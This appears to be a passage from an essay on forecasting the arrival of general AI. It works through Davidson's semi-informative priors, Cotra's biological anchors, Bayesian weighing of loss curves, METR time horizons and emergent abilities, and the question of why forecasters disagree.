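Davidson objects that, before any research, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent within ten years. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99 percent. Nobody should have believed these figures when research began in 1956, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson compares the mistake to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month, when most buildings last far longer.

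His remedy is to choose the first-year probability separately. His framework has four inputs: the start date, the definition of a trial, the probability that the first trial succeeds, and a number that sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. With Davidson's usual value for the last input and a first-year probability of 1/N, the formula becomes:

chance of success within m years = m/(N + n + m − 1)

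Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The table shows the chance of general AI within ten years of the end of 2026.

| Counting starts in | Laplace's rule (first-year probability 1/2) | First-year probability 1/100 | First-year probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 12% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 2012 | 40% | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| 2020 | 59% | 8.7% | 3.2% |

The start date barely matters if the first-year probability is 1/300, Davidson's central choice, because someone who expected a long wait from the beginning learns little from a few decades of failure. The result then depends mainly on the first-year probability, which Davidson chooses using reference classes.

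Davidson considers the most relevant class to be ambitious technologies that an established scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and then lowers his estimate because the list leaves out failures. A 25 percent chance of success within a century corresponds to a first-year probability of 1/300. A second class is developments that transformed work and society. He counts two in history, which suggests a first-year probability below 1/130. He also checks what the method implies for other technologies. If scientists were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020 and fewer than one is likely to arrive in two decades, the first-year probability for each should be below 1/100. The last class is notable mathematical conjectures, of which about 1 in 170 was solved each year. This class has the best data but resembles general AI the least,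 and the data predate AI systems that prove theorems.

Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, a forum post announcing the work, noted that the same prior should then apply to mind reading or to medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson's third class addresses this worry, though only with rough numbers. A harsher commenter, on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to the framework from the research group Epoch AI, called the framework useless because AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. The starting probability can be restated without referring to a first trial. A first-year probability of 1/300 means an even chance of success within 299 years, so a forecaster can ask whether that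 would have been a reasonable expectation in 1956, which is a hard question but a meaningful one.

Counting calendar years also doesn't account for how much work people do in them. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total research done so far, or as a 1 percent increase in the compute used for the largest training run. Both quantities have grown quickly, so many such trials fit into the years to 2036. His central estimate for general AI by 2036 is 4 percent with calendar years, 8 percent with research and 15 percent with compute. After weighting all three, and giving 10 percent to the possibility that general AI can't be built, he arrives at 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent. If general AI hasn't arrived by 2025, the central estimate drops to 4.6 percent.

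These are the beliefs of an imaginary person who went into isolation in 1956 and received yearly reports on research effort, compute and whether general AI existed yet. They leave out everything AI systems have learned to do, so 4.6 percent is a starting point and a poor forecast for anyone who has seen AI's work in mathematics in 2026. They still show how much a more extreme forecast depends on other evidence. The highest figure in Davidson's summary of his results is 28 percent by 2036, so someone at 90 percent needs a great deal of evidence from elsewhere. Yarrow Bouchard's figure of less than 1 in 1,000 by the end of 2032 is just as far from what the record of failure supports, and Bouchard's arguments about how AI learns have to justify the difference. The calendar-year formula, counting from 1956, gives a figure that low only if N is more than 5,900, which means that a person in 1956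 would have had to give general AI no better than an even chance of arriving within 5,900 years.

### Biological anchors

A forecaster can also estimate what general AI would need. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra did this for Open Philanthropy in a long draft report known as Bio Anchors. Her target was transformative AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes as AI that brings a transition as impressive as the Industrial Revolution. The method works as follows:

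1. Estimate how much computation a human brain performs. Davidson uses a median estimate of about 10^15 operations per second, from a companion report by Joe Carlsmith.
2. Use biology to guess how much compute it would take to train an AI of similar ability. One guess, or anchor, is all the computation in a person's brain up to the age of 30. That is about 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^24 operations. At the other extreme is all the computation in animals' nervous systems during evolution, about 10^41 operations. Other anchors depend on whether the AI must plan over seconds or years.
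3. Give each anchor a weight, which produces a probability for each possible requirement.
4. Project how much compute developers will be able to use each year, from their spending, the price of hardware and the efficiency of algorithms.
5. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that developers could meet by then.

The median date was about 2053. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040, and by 2026 even that looked late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares her inputs with later data. Her estimates of spending and hardware prices were close. But she expected effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of 10.7. Most of the gap came from algorithms. She expected their efficiency to improve by 30 percent a year, but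 the later estimate was 200 percent.

Cotra based her figure mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, an efficiency improvement of about 68 percent a year. She then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for such a narrow test but not for transformative AI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching an old image model was an easy task. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any other main input.

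A simplified sum shows why the error mattered so much. Suppose general AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, or twelve tenfold steps. The number of years to reach it is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of yearly growth:

- At 3.6 times a year, it takes about 22 years, which means 2042.
- At 10.7 times a year, it takes about 12 years, which means 2032.
- With Cotra's other inputs unchanged and only the algorithms corrected, growth is 3.6/1.3 × 3, or 8.3 times a year. It then takes about 13 years, which means 2033.

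One correction removes most of the error. The sum is much cruder than Cotra's model and doesn't reproduce its dates, but the full model behaves similarly. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into a 2023 version extended by Davidson, its date moved from 2043 to 2030.

The much-mocked anchors mattered less than the growth rates. At Cotra's growth rate, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by less than two years. An error in a growth rate compounds every year. Over 20 years, a 30 percent yearly improvement makes algorithms about 190 times as efficient, while a 200 percent yearly improvement makes them 3.5 billion times as efficient. Astral Codex Ten also reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result.

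*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, argues that this is not reassuring. It notes that nematode worms account for more than 90 percent of the computation in the evolution anchor, though their nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how humans evolved. If a method produces one absurd anchor, averaging it with an equally extreme one on the other side hides the fault and leaves no reason to trust the anchors in between. The reply adds that rough estimates work only when each input is roughly right. Five inputs that are each wrong by a factor of two typically give a combined error of a factor between four and five, but one wildly wrong input ruins the estimate. Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress was wrong by only a factor of 2.3 (3.0 against 1.3), which would usually be tolerable, but the error compounded because the model applied the figure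 every year.

The two sides also disagree about whether the model missed a new kind of progress. Yudkowsky had argued that some discovery would make the calculation irrelevant. According to the reply, test-time compute (letting a model reason for longer before it answers) was such a discovery. Astral Codex Ten considers the change too small to explain much of an error spread over twelve orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky's argument for earlier dates did not depend on who is right about this. He reasoned that either deep learning would succeed before the 2050s or researchers would have decades to find something better, and that both possibilities pointed to a date before Cotra's median.

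Forecasters could have found the flaw in another input without later data. Cotra judged that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays a reader's observation that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. An estimate of the current state of AI shouldn't come out the same in 2000 and 2040, and a forecaster can check any input for this problem when making the forecast.

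Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and gave readers a tool to change them. Yet the model put less than a 10 percent chance on dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that the model's range of dates was too narrow because it used a single value for the rate of algorithmic progress instead of a distribution. With a range of, say, 30 to 200 percent for that input, the model would have given early dates far more weight.

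### When some amounts of compute are ruled out

A forecast like Cotra's assigns a probability to each tenfold step in compute. When a new argument rules out some steps, forecasters disagree about how to redistribute the probability those steps had.

Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance that general AI needs at most six tenfold increases in effective compute from today's level, 50 percent that it needs seven to twelve, and 30 percent that it needs more. They then accept a good argument that twelve would be enough. They could drop the last probability to zero and scale up the other two in proportion, to 29 percent (20/70) for at most six and 71 percent for seven to twelve. A person with no idea which of ten boxes holds a prize should do the same after opening three and finding them empty.

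That can be wrong if the 20 percent had a separate basis. For example, the forecaster may give a new training method a 20 percent chance of working, and believe that general AI will need at most six steps if the method works and more if it doesn't. The argument about twelve steps concerned existing methods, so it gives no reason to raise the new method's chance of working. The first group should stay at 20 percent, and the whole 30 percent should move to the middle group, which rises to 80 percent.

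This follows from Bayes's rule, though it may seem to violate it. Before hearing the argument, the forecaster thought existing methods had a 62.5 percent chance of being enough within twelve steps (50 out of the 80 percent in which the new method fails). If this chance is the same whether or not the new method works, the argument rules out 37.5 percent of the cases in which the new method works and 37.5 percent of those in which it doesn't. The first group shrinks from 20 points to 12.5, the total from 100 to 62.5, and 12.5/62.5 is still 20 percent.

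The forecaster can therefore scale up the remaining probabilities only if the original weights were relative, meaning that the forecaster judged some amounts more likely than others without having separate reasons for the probability of any one amount. A weight that represents a separate bet should change only if the new argument is relevant to that bet.

People who favor scaling up can fairly reply that an argument for twelve steps being enough usually works almost as well for eleven or ten, so the probability shouldn't be concentrated just below twelve. Putting 80 percent on a band of six steps also implies more precision than most forecasters can defend. Both points justify moving some probability back towards the smaller amounts, and the right figure for the first group will often be between 20 and 29 percent. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate,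 this is the probability that developers will have enough compute by about the end of 2032.

### Reporting a range of priors

Since no single prior is clearly right, a forecaster should report several and list the inputs behind each, so that a reader who disagrees can see which input to change. Davidson does this for a low, a central and a high estimate, and advises against taking any digit after the first seriously. For the ten years from the end of 2026, a forecaster who counts calendar years as Davidson does could report about 3 percent, with a range from 1 to 9 percent. The low end would use a first-year probability of 1/1,000 and count from 1956, and the high end would use 1/100 and count from 2020.

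To combine several priors into one probability, a forecaster should weight them by how plausible they were before the record of failure, then update the weights on that record. In Davidson's example, three priors start with equal weights and have first-year probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. Under these priors, the chances of 64 failures up to 2020 were 12, 61 and 94 percent. The updated weights are therefore 7, 36 and 56 percent, and the combined chance of general AI by 2036 is 5.4 percent. Keeping the weights equal would give 9.5 percent, because the first prior, under which success by 2020 was likely, would still have a third of the weight.

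The report should also state which evidence each figure already includes. A model like Cotra's uses the growth of compute, so a forecaster who starts from its output and then raises the number because compute is growing counts that growth twice. The report should list the figures from different methods separately. If a count of failures gives 3 percent and a resource model gives 70 percent, weighting them equally produces about 37 percent, and a reader who sees only that number can't tell that the forecast depends almost entirely on how much to trust the resource model.

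## Weighing trends and breakthroughs as evidence

A forecaster who has chosen a prior still has to decide how far each new result should move it. News about AI arrives almost every week, usually with somebody's claim about what it proves. Bayes's rule suggests a more careful routine:

1. Name the hypotheses that could explain the observation, including dull ones such as a quirk of measurement.
2. Estimate how probable the observation would be under each hypothesis. Only the ratios between these probabilities matter.
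3. Find out how the observation became public, and whether anyone would have published the opposite result.
4. When several observations share a cause, judge each one in the light of those already counted.

People often skip the fourth step. Suppose a new model proves a hard theorem, and a forecaster thinks this is three times as likely if AI will soon do most research as it is if AI won't. A week later the same model proves a second theorem of similar difficulty. After the first proof, the second was likely either way, with a probability of perhaps 95 percent if AI will soon do most research and 85 percent if it won't. The second proof's likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.1, and the two proofs together give about 3.4. If the forecaster instead treated ten such proofs as independent and counted a ratio of 3 for each, the combined ratio would be about 59,000, which is enough to make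 almost anyone certain.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that we should therefore track progress in prediction.

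GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to a summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-4 typically assigned the correct next token a probability of about 40 percent, and the later model about 47 percent. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but the summary includes no examples, so the prediction is hard to check.

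Cotra and Denain of METR estimated a sevenfold speedup by fitting two straight lines to the record of loss, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since widened that estimate to between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months if the faster rate continues and almost three years at the slower one.

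The slower rate is an average over two very different periods. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, about as much as the first fitted line predicts for the whole period from 2022 to February 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the loss then differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. How much faster the recent rate looks therefore depends on the baseline period. If the model at 0.76 dates from the middle of 2026, loss fell by an average of about 0.045 a year after GPT-4, and the recent rate is three and a half times that average.

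### Why the loss fell faster

One explanation is that research itself has sped up because AI now does part of it. METR's evidence for this comes from a different company, Anthropic, where it assessed in November 2026 how much AI was accelerating research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

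The rival explanation is that OpenAI stalled and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) points out that the break coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as bringing together the results of two years of research. gw says it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and use its accumulated computing power in a few larger training runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were long enough for another big run. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

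The scaling formula L = E + A·C^(−α) gives some support to gw. If effective compute C multiplies by a factor g every year, then

yearly rate of fall in loss = α · ln(g) · (L − E)

Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown because, with steady growth in compute, loss falls more slowly as it approaches its floor E. For loss to fall seven times faster, ln(g), the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in effective compute, has to rise at least sevenfold. If effective compute for OpenAI's models had been growing tenfold a year before 2026, it would have had to grow ten-millionfold a year afterwards, which is far beyond any estimate. If it instead grew tenfold a year in 2026, it grew only about 1.4-fold a year before that, which would look like a stall. This calculation assumes that one formula fits all 13 models, which may not be true if OpenAI changed its training data substantially.

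A third possible explanation is that the test text favors recent models. Toby Ord raised this worry because OpenAI measured loss on code and newer models train on more code. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared training recipes and data from 2019 to 2025. They rejected loss on a fixed text as a measure because their models had learned from different data, and used scores on ten fairly easy tests instead. In their small models, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. If data matters that much at OpenAI too, a change in the training mix could greatly change the loss on one kind of text.

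Some evidence against this comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, which found that publicly downloadable models' losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection agreed closely. These are other companies' models, so the result only partly answers Ord. Don't Worry About the Vase also mentions a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so an uncorrected change could make progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was.

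The table below uses illustrative figures to show how to weigh the evidence. It adds a fourth hypothesis, popular before 2026, that pretraining has nearly reached its limit.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of a break this steep | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research has become lastingly faster | 30% | 50% | 49% |
| OpenAI stalled, then caught up | 30% | 40% | 39% |
| The test text flatters recent models | 10% | 30% | 10% |
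| Pretraining has nearly reached its limit | 30% | 2% | 2% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the sum of all four products (30.6 percent). The likelihood ratio between a lasting speedup and a limit is 50/2, or 25. Between a lasting speedup and a catch-up it is 50/40, or 1.25, so the evidence barely favors one over the other. A forecaster who considered only the speedup and the limit, and began at 50 percent for each, would finish 96 percent sure of a lasting speedup, mostly because of leaving out the other two rows. The result is also sensitive to the second column of percentages. Someone who accepts the calculation about effective compute might give a lasting speedup only a 10 percent chance of producing so steep a break, and would then finish at 16 percent instead of 49. The explanations can also overlap, since a laboratory can use AI to catch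 up.

### Anthropic's curve and what would settle the matter

Kaplan remarks that laboratories rarely share loss data. OpenAI shared its own after months of unusually rapid improvement, and nobody outside the company saw the curve while it was flat. This timing matters little when comparing explanations of the break in OpenAI's curve, but it makes it doubtful that OpenAI is typical of the industry, because companies with unremarkable curves have less reason to share them.

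Anthropic's curve is better evidence on that point. Kaplan published it on 4 December 2026 in response to OpenAI's, so its shape probably had less influence on the decision to publish it. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR suggests that part of the difference arises because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different texts, so their loss values aren't comparable, but the shapes of the curves still suggest that much of OpenAI's sharp break was recovery from a stall. They also suggest a milder speedup at Anthropic, which catching up doesn't explain because Anthropic's loss had never stopped falling.

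More data could separate the explanations:

| Data | If research is lastingly faster | If OpenAI caught up | If the test text is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of the next few base models | Keep falling at about the 2026 rate | Fall more slowly once the backlog is used up | Depend on further changes to the training data |
| Loss plotted against training compute | New models do better than the old curve predicts, by a growing margin | A single improvement, or a jump in compute after a gap | New models do better on code only |
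| Loss on recent text of other kinds | Also breaks sharply | Also breaks sharply | Breaks much less |

Raschka has asked for the second of these, the same plot with training compute in place of dates, which only OpenAI can supply. The first will come with time, although a forecaster should count models that share a pretraining run as one observation. The same caution applies to METR's graph of Anthropic's capabilities. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it with several trend lines and noticed that two of the unreleased models shared dates with public ones, probably because they were versions of the same pretrained model. The points were also fitted quite well by a single jump from a larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

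### Why the capability indexes show no break

If OpenAI's models suddenly became much better at prediction, we would expect a sudden gain in what they can do. Two measures that combine results from many tests, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's own index, show no such gain at that time. On 5 December, three METR researchers offered a possible reason, which Techkoll describes. Models also differ in how well they use a long output, for instance by reasoning for many steps before they answer. Getting better at this can raise test scores while pretraining loss barely moves, and both indexes let models use output flexibly. OpenAI's models may have relied on better prediction and better use of output in different proportions over the years. METR released this as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

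The suggestion fits what happened before 2026. One of Kaplan's objections to a limit based on loss is that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities, as measured by the ECI and other metrics, while loss barely changed. Lorica adds two more problems from the same post: such a limit would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

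It fits 2026 less well. Ivanov fitted a formula to 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best such models. So roughly half of the gain came with lower loss. If the share is similar at OpenAI, a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls should show up in the index unless the other half of the gain slowed down at about the same time. That could have happened, or a few months of noisy scores may be too little to reveal a break. The lack of a break also makes it more likely that the test text is misleading. If a steady index is twice as probable under that hypothesis as under the others, the hypothesis's probability rises from 10 percent in the first table to 18 percent.

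People also disagree about the cause of an earlier speedup in the ECI, whose slope roughly doubled in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), this was an acceleration of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's had a similar doubling only in late 2025. Many people explain the second speedup by AI's help with research, but nobody explained the first that way, because the AI agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have just adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. This is a serious alternative to METR's conclusion about Anthropic. As in gw's objection about OpenAI, a delay inside one company could look like a change in the pace of the whole field.

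Even the 2024 speedup depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports no acceleration on one of its four metrics, a set of unusual programming tasks, where a single straight line fits the data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at conditions like these, which may be why progress there stayed steady.

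### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Loss can also fall steadily while performance on a particular task stays at zero and then rises sharply. Researchers call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many such jumps were a mirage produced by how researchers scored the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that continuous measures would show smooth and predictable progress.

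All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden to someone who sees only the final scores. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right 50 percent of the time, independently of the others, it succeeds on 0.1 percent of questions. At 70 percent per token it succeeds on 3 percent, at 90 percent on 35 percent, and at 99 percent on 90 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a simpler example, in which a hidden score rises with the logarithm of scale and the test reports only whether that score has passed a threshold. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1, though nothing in the model changed abruptly.

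Later work shows that scoring doesn't explain every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of tasks for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Models with equal loss performed equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, performance improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. On the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability a model gave to the correct option. A third measure, the Brier score, improved somewhat before the threshold, but they argue that a better Brier score does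 not always mean that a model has become better at the task.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes the original argument. It says that in tasks such as modular arithmetic, jumps remain when the measure changes. It also questions a test that researchers had used to show that emergence is rare. The test divides the total rise in scores across a series of models by the median rise from one model to the next, and counts a result as emergent only if it is above 100. Four models that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get 8.5 and fail, though most people would call the last step a jump.

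In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), training runs that differed only in their random starting point fell into two clusters on a test of adding long numbers, one that had learned to do it and one that hadn't. The clusters remained under a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. So whether a particular model has an ability can be partly chance, even if the average over many runs would rise smoothly.

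A score near zero on a hard test is weak evidence in either direction. A model whose loss is still above the threshold will score near zero whether the next model is about to learn the task or won't learn it for a decade, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. This is one reason people were wrong to take very low scores on software tasks in 2023 as a sign of a lasting limit. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they take a sudden rise as a sign that progress in general has sped up, since steady progress can produce the same rise. A threshold found for one set of models also can't be applied to another. The value of 2.2 applies to one text, one tokenizer and one design, and can't be compared with the losses of 0.76 to 0.99 that OpenAI measured on its own code.

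### The time horizon and its limits

METR's time horizon tries to measure ability directly, in units that anyone can understand. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how it works. METR assembled 228 software tasks, each with a program that scores the result. Software engineers attempted the tasks, typically about four times each, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure. AIs then attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted a curve for each AI:

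ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p is the probability that the AI succeeds, a measures the AI's ability, and b measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the t at which p is one half. GPT-4's is about four minutes.

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports a later estimate of about 3.5 months for recent models, or a factor of ten a year. The horizon grew from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to nearly five hours for a leading model in December 2025. That is a little over six doublings in 33 months, or about one every five months. Projected forward at one doubling every four months, the horizon would reach about 30 hours by November 2026.

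METR updated the measure on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had to include more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where a task needs judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so a trend measured on such tasks may overstate progress on other intellectual work.

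Doublings also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AIs without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nearly three of the six doublings since GPT-4 fell in that easy range, so the early part of the plot exaggerates how much the models improved. This doesn't refute the trend, and Nguyen and Fithian say they don't dispute the exponential growth.

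Forecasters can rely more on the growth rate of METR's time horizons than on a single horizon, such as "this model can do five hours of work". In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between engineers would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

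Outside software, even the idea of a horizon becomes less useful. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) had workers evaluate AI's performance on thousands of text-based tasks from ordinary jobs, and found that success fell much less steeply with length than in METR's data, which means b in the formula was smaller. If b is 0.6, an AI with a five-hour horizon at 50 percent success has a horizon of about one hour at 80 percent. If b is 0.2, its horizon at 80 percent is about two and a half minutes. (Both values of b are illustrative.) The same gain in ability that doubles the horizon in the first case multiplies it by eight in the second. When task length predicts difficulty only weakly, a large rise in the horizon may therefore reflect only a modest improvement in ability.

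### Solved problems and unreported attempts

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which nobody had made progress on the main result for at least ten years. Willison (2026) reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found them for less than $2,000 per problem. OpenAI released versions of the proofs that Lean can check, a paper, and the model's own reconstruction of how it reached the proofs, but not the prompts. Willison also noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

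Some claims don't depend on the missing number. The proofs are correct, so an AI system can solve some problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for a decade, however many others it failed to solve. Anyone who had called this impossible was wrong. But a forecaster who wants to know how much of mathematics AI can do needs the success rate, and can infer almost nothing about it from ten successes alone.

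Suppose one hypothesis is that the model solves half of such problems, and another is that it solves one in a hundred. If OpenAI kept trying new problems until it had ten solutions, it would announce ten under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. If it had tried exactly 20 problems, chosen beforehand, ten successes would have a probability of about 18 percent under the first hypothesis and about 2 in a thousand trillion under the second, a ratio of around 10^14. The ten proofs can therefore be worthless or overwhelming as evidence about the success rate, depending on how many problems OpenAI tried, which it did not report. The cost per solution also depends on that number. If each failure also cost $2,000, a solution cost $4,000 with 20 attempts and $400,000 with 2,000.

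The choice of problems also matters. A question can go ten years without progress because it is very hard or because few people worked on it, and progress on the second kind is weaker evidence of how AI compares with the best mathematicians. Sceptics also select their evidence when they share one absurd chatbot answer without saying how many sensible ones came before it. Either side can avoid this by listing the tasks before the model attempts them and then reporting every result.

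## Telling whether a belief rests on evidence or on a prior

Someone whose view barely shifts after a striking result may have reasoned correctly, although people on each side of the scaling debate accuse the other side of ignoring evidence. Suppose one person gives a claim about AI a probability of 5 percent and another gives it 80 percent. Both then see a result that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying their odds by 4 takes the first person to about 17 percent and the second to about 94 percent. Both followed Bayes's rule exactly, and their probabilities ended up slightly further apart.

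More results of the same strength, each independent of the others, do bring them together:

| Results seen | Doubter | Believer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 80% | 75 |
| 1 | 17% | 94% | 77 |
| 2 | 46% | 98% | 53 |
| 3 | 77% | 99.6% | 23 |
| 4 | 93% | 99.9% | 7 |

In every row the believer's odds are 76 times the doubter's. More evidence doesn't change that ratio, but it eventually makes it unimportant, because odds of 13 to 1 and 1,024 to 1 both mean "almost certainly". A more extreme prior takes longer to overcome. Yarrow Bouchard's prior of 1 in 1,000 needs a combined likelihood ratio of 999 to reach 50 percent, or about five such results.

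So the size of a disagreement is weak evidence of whose belief rests on a prior. How far each person changed their estimate in response to the evidence is a better sign. A doubter who goes from 5 percent to 17 has responded as fully as the believer has, while one who stays at 5 has not. People rarely publish their probabilities both before and after a result, so anyone judging them has to look for indirect signs.

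### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior, update by Bayes's rule, and have common knowledge of their current probabilities for some event, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have never shown each other their evidence.

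Suppose, for example, that Ann and Bo both start at 50 percent on some claim. Each privately runs a test that comes out positive 75 percent of the time if the claim is true and 25 percent of the time if it is false. Ann's test is positive, so she moves to 75 percent, and Bo's is negative, so he moves to 25 percent. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out the other's result. The two results cancel, so both return to 50 percent. Aumann's general proof considers every situation compatible with the two people's common knowledge. If Ann's probability is the same in all of these situations, it must also equal the average over them, which is the probability given the common knowledge alone. The same reasoning applies to Bo, so their probabilities match.

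The scaling debate fails almost every condition. Forecasters don't share a prior. Applying Laplace's rule to the years without general AI gives a 12 percent chance of it arriving in the next decade if the count starts in 1956, and 59 percent if it starts in 2020. Forecasters also define general AI differently, so they often aren't predicting the same event. Their probabilities aren't common knowledge either, because many say only "soon" or "not soon", and listeners discount what laboratory staff say because the staff have money at stake.

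People also don't always update as the theorem requires. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, says that his median date for superintelligence is decades away if he has lately been talking with Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years away if he has been talking with Daniel Kokotajlo. Hearing from either of them should move a Bayesian, but once he has heard both, the order of the conversations should make no difference.

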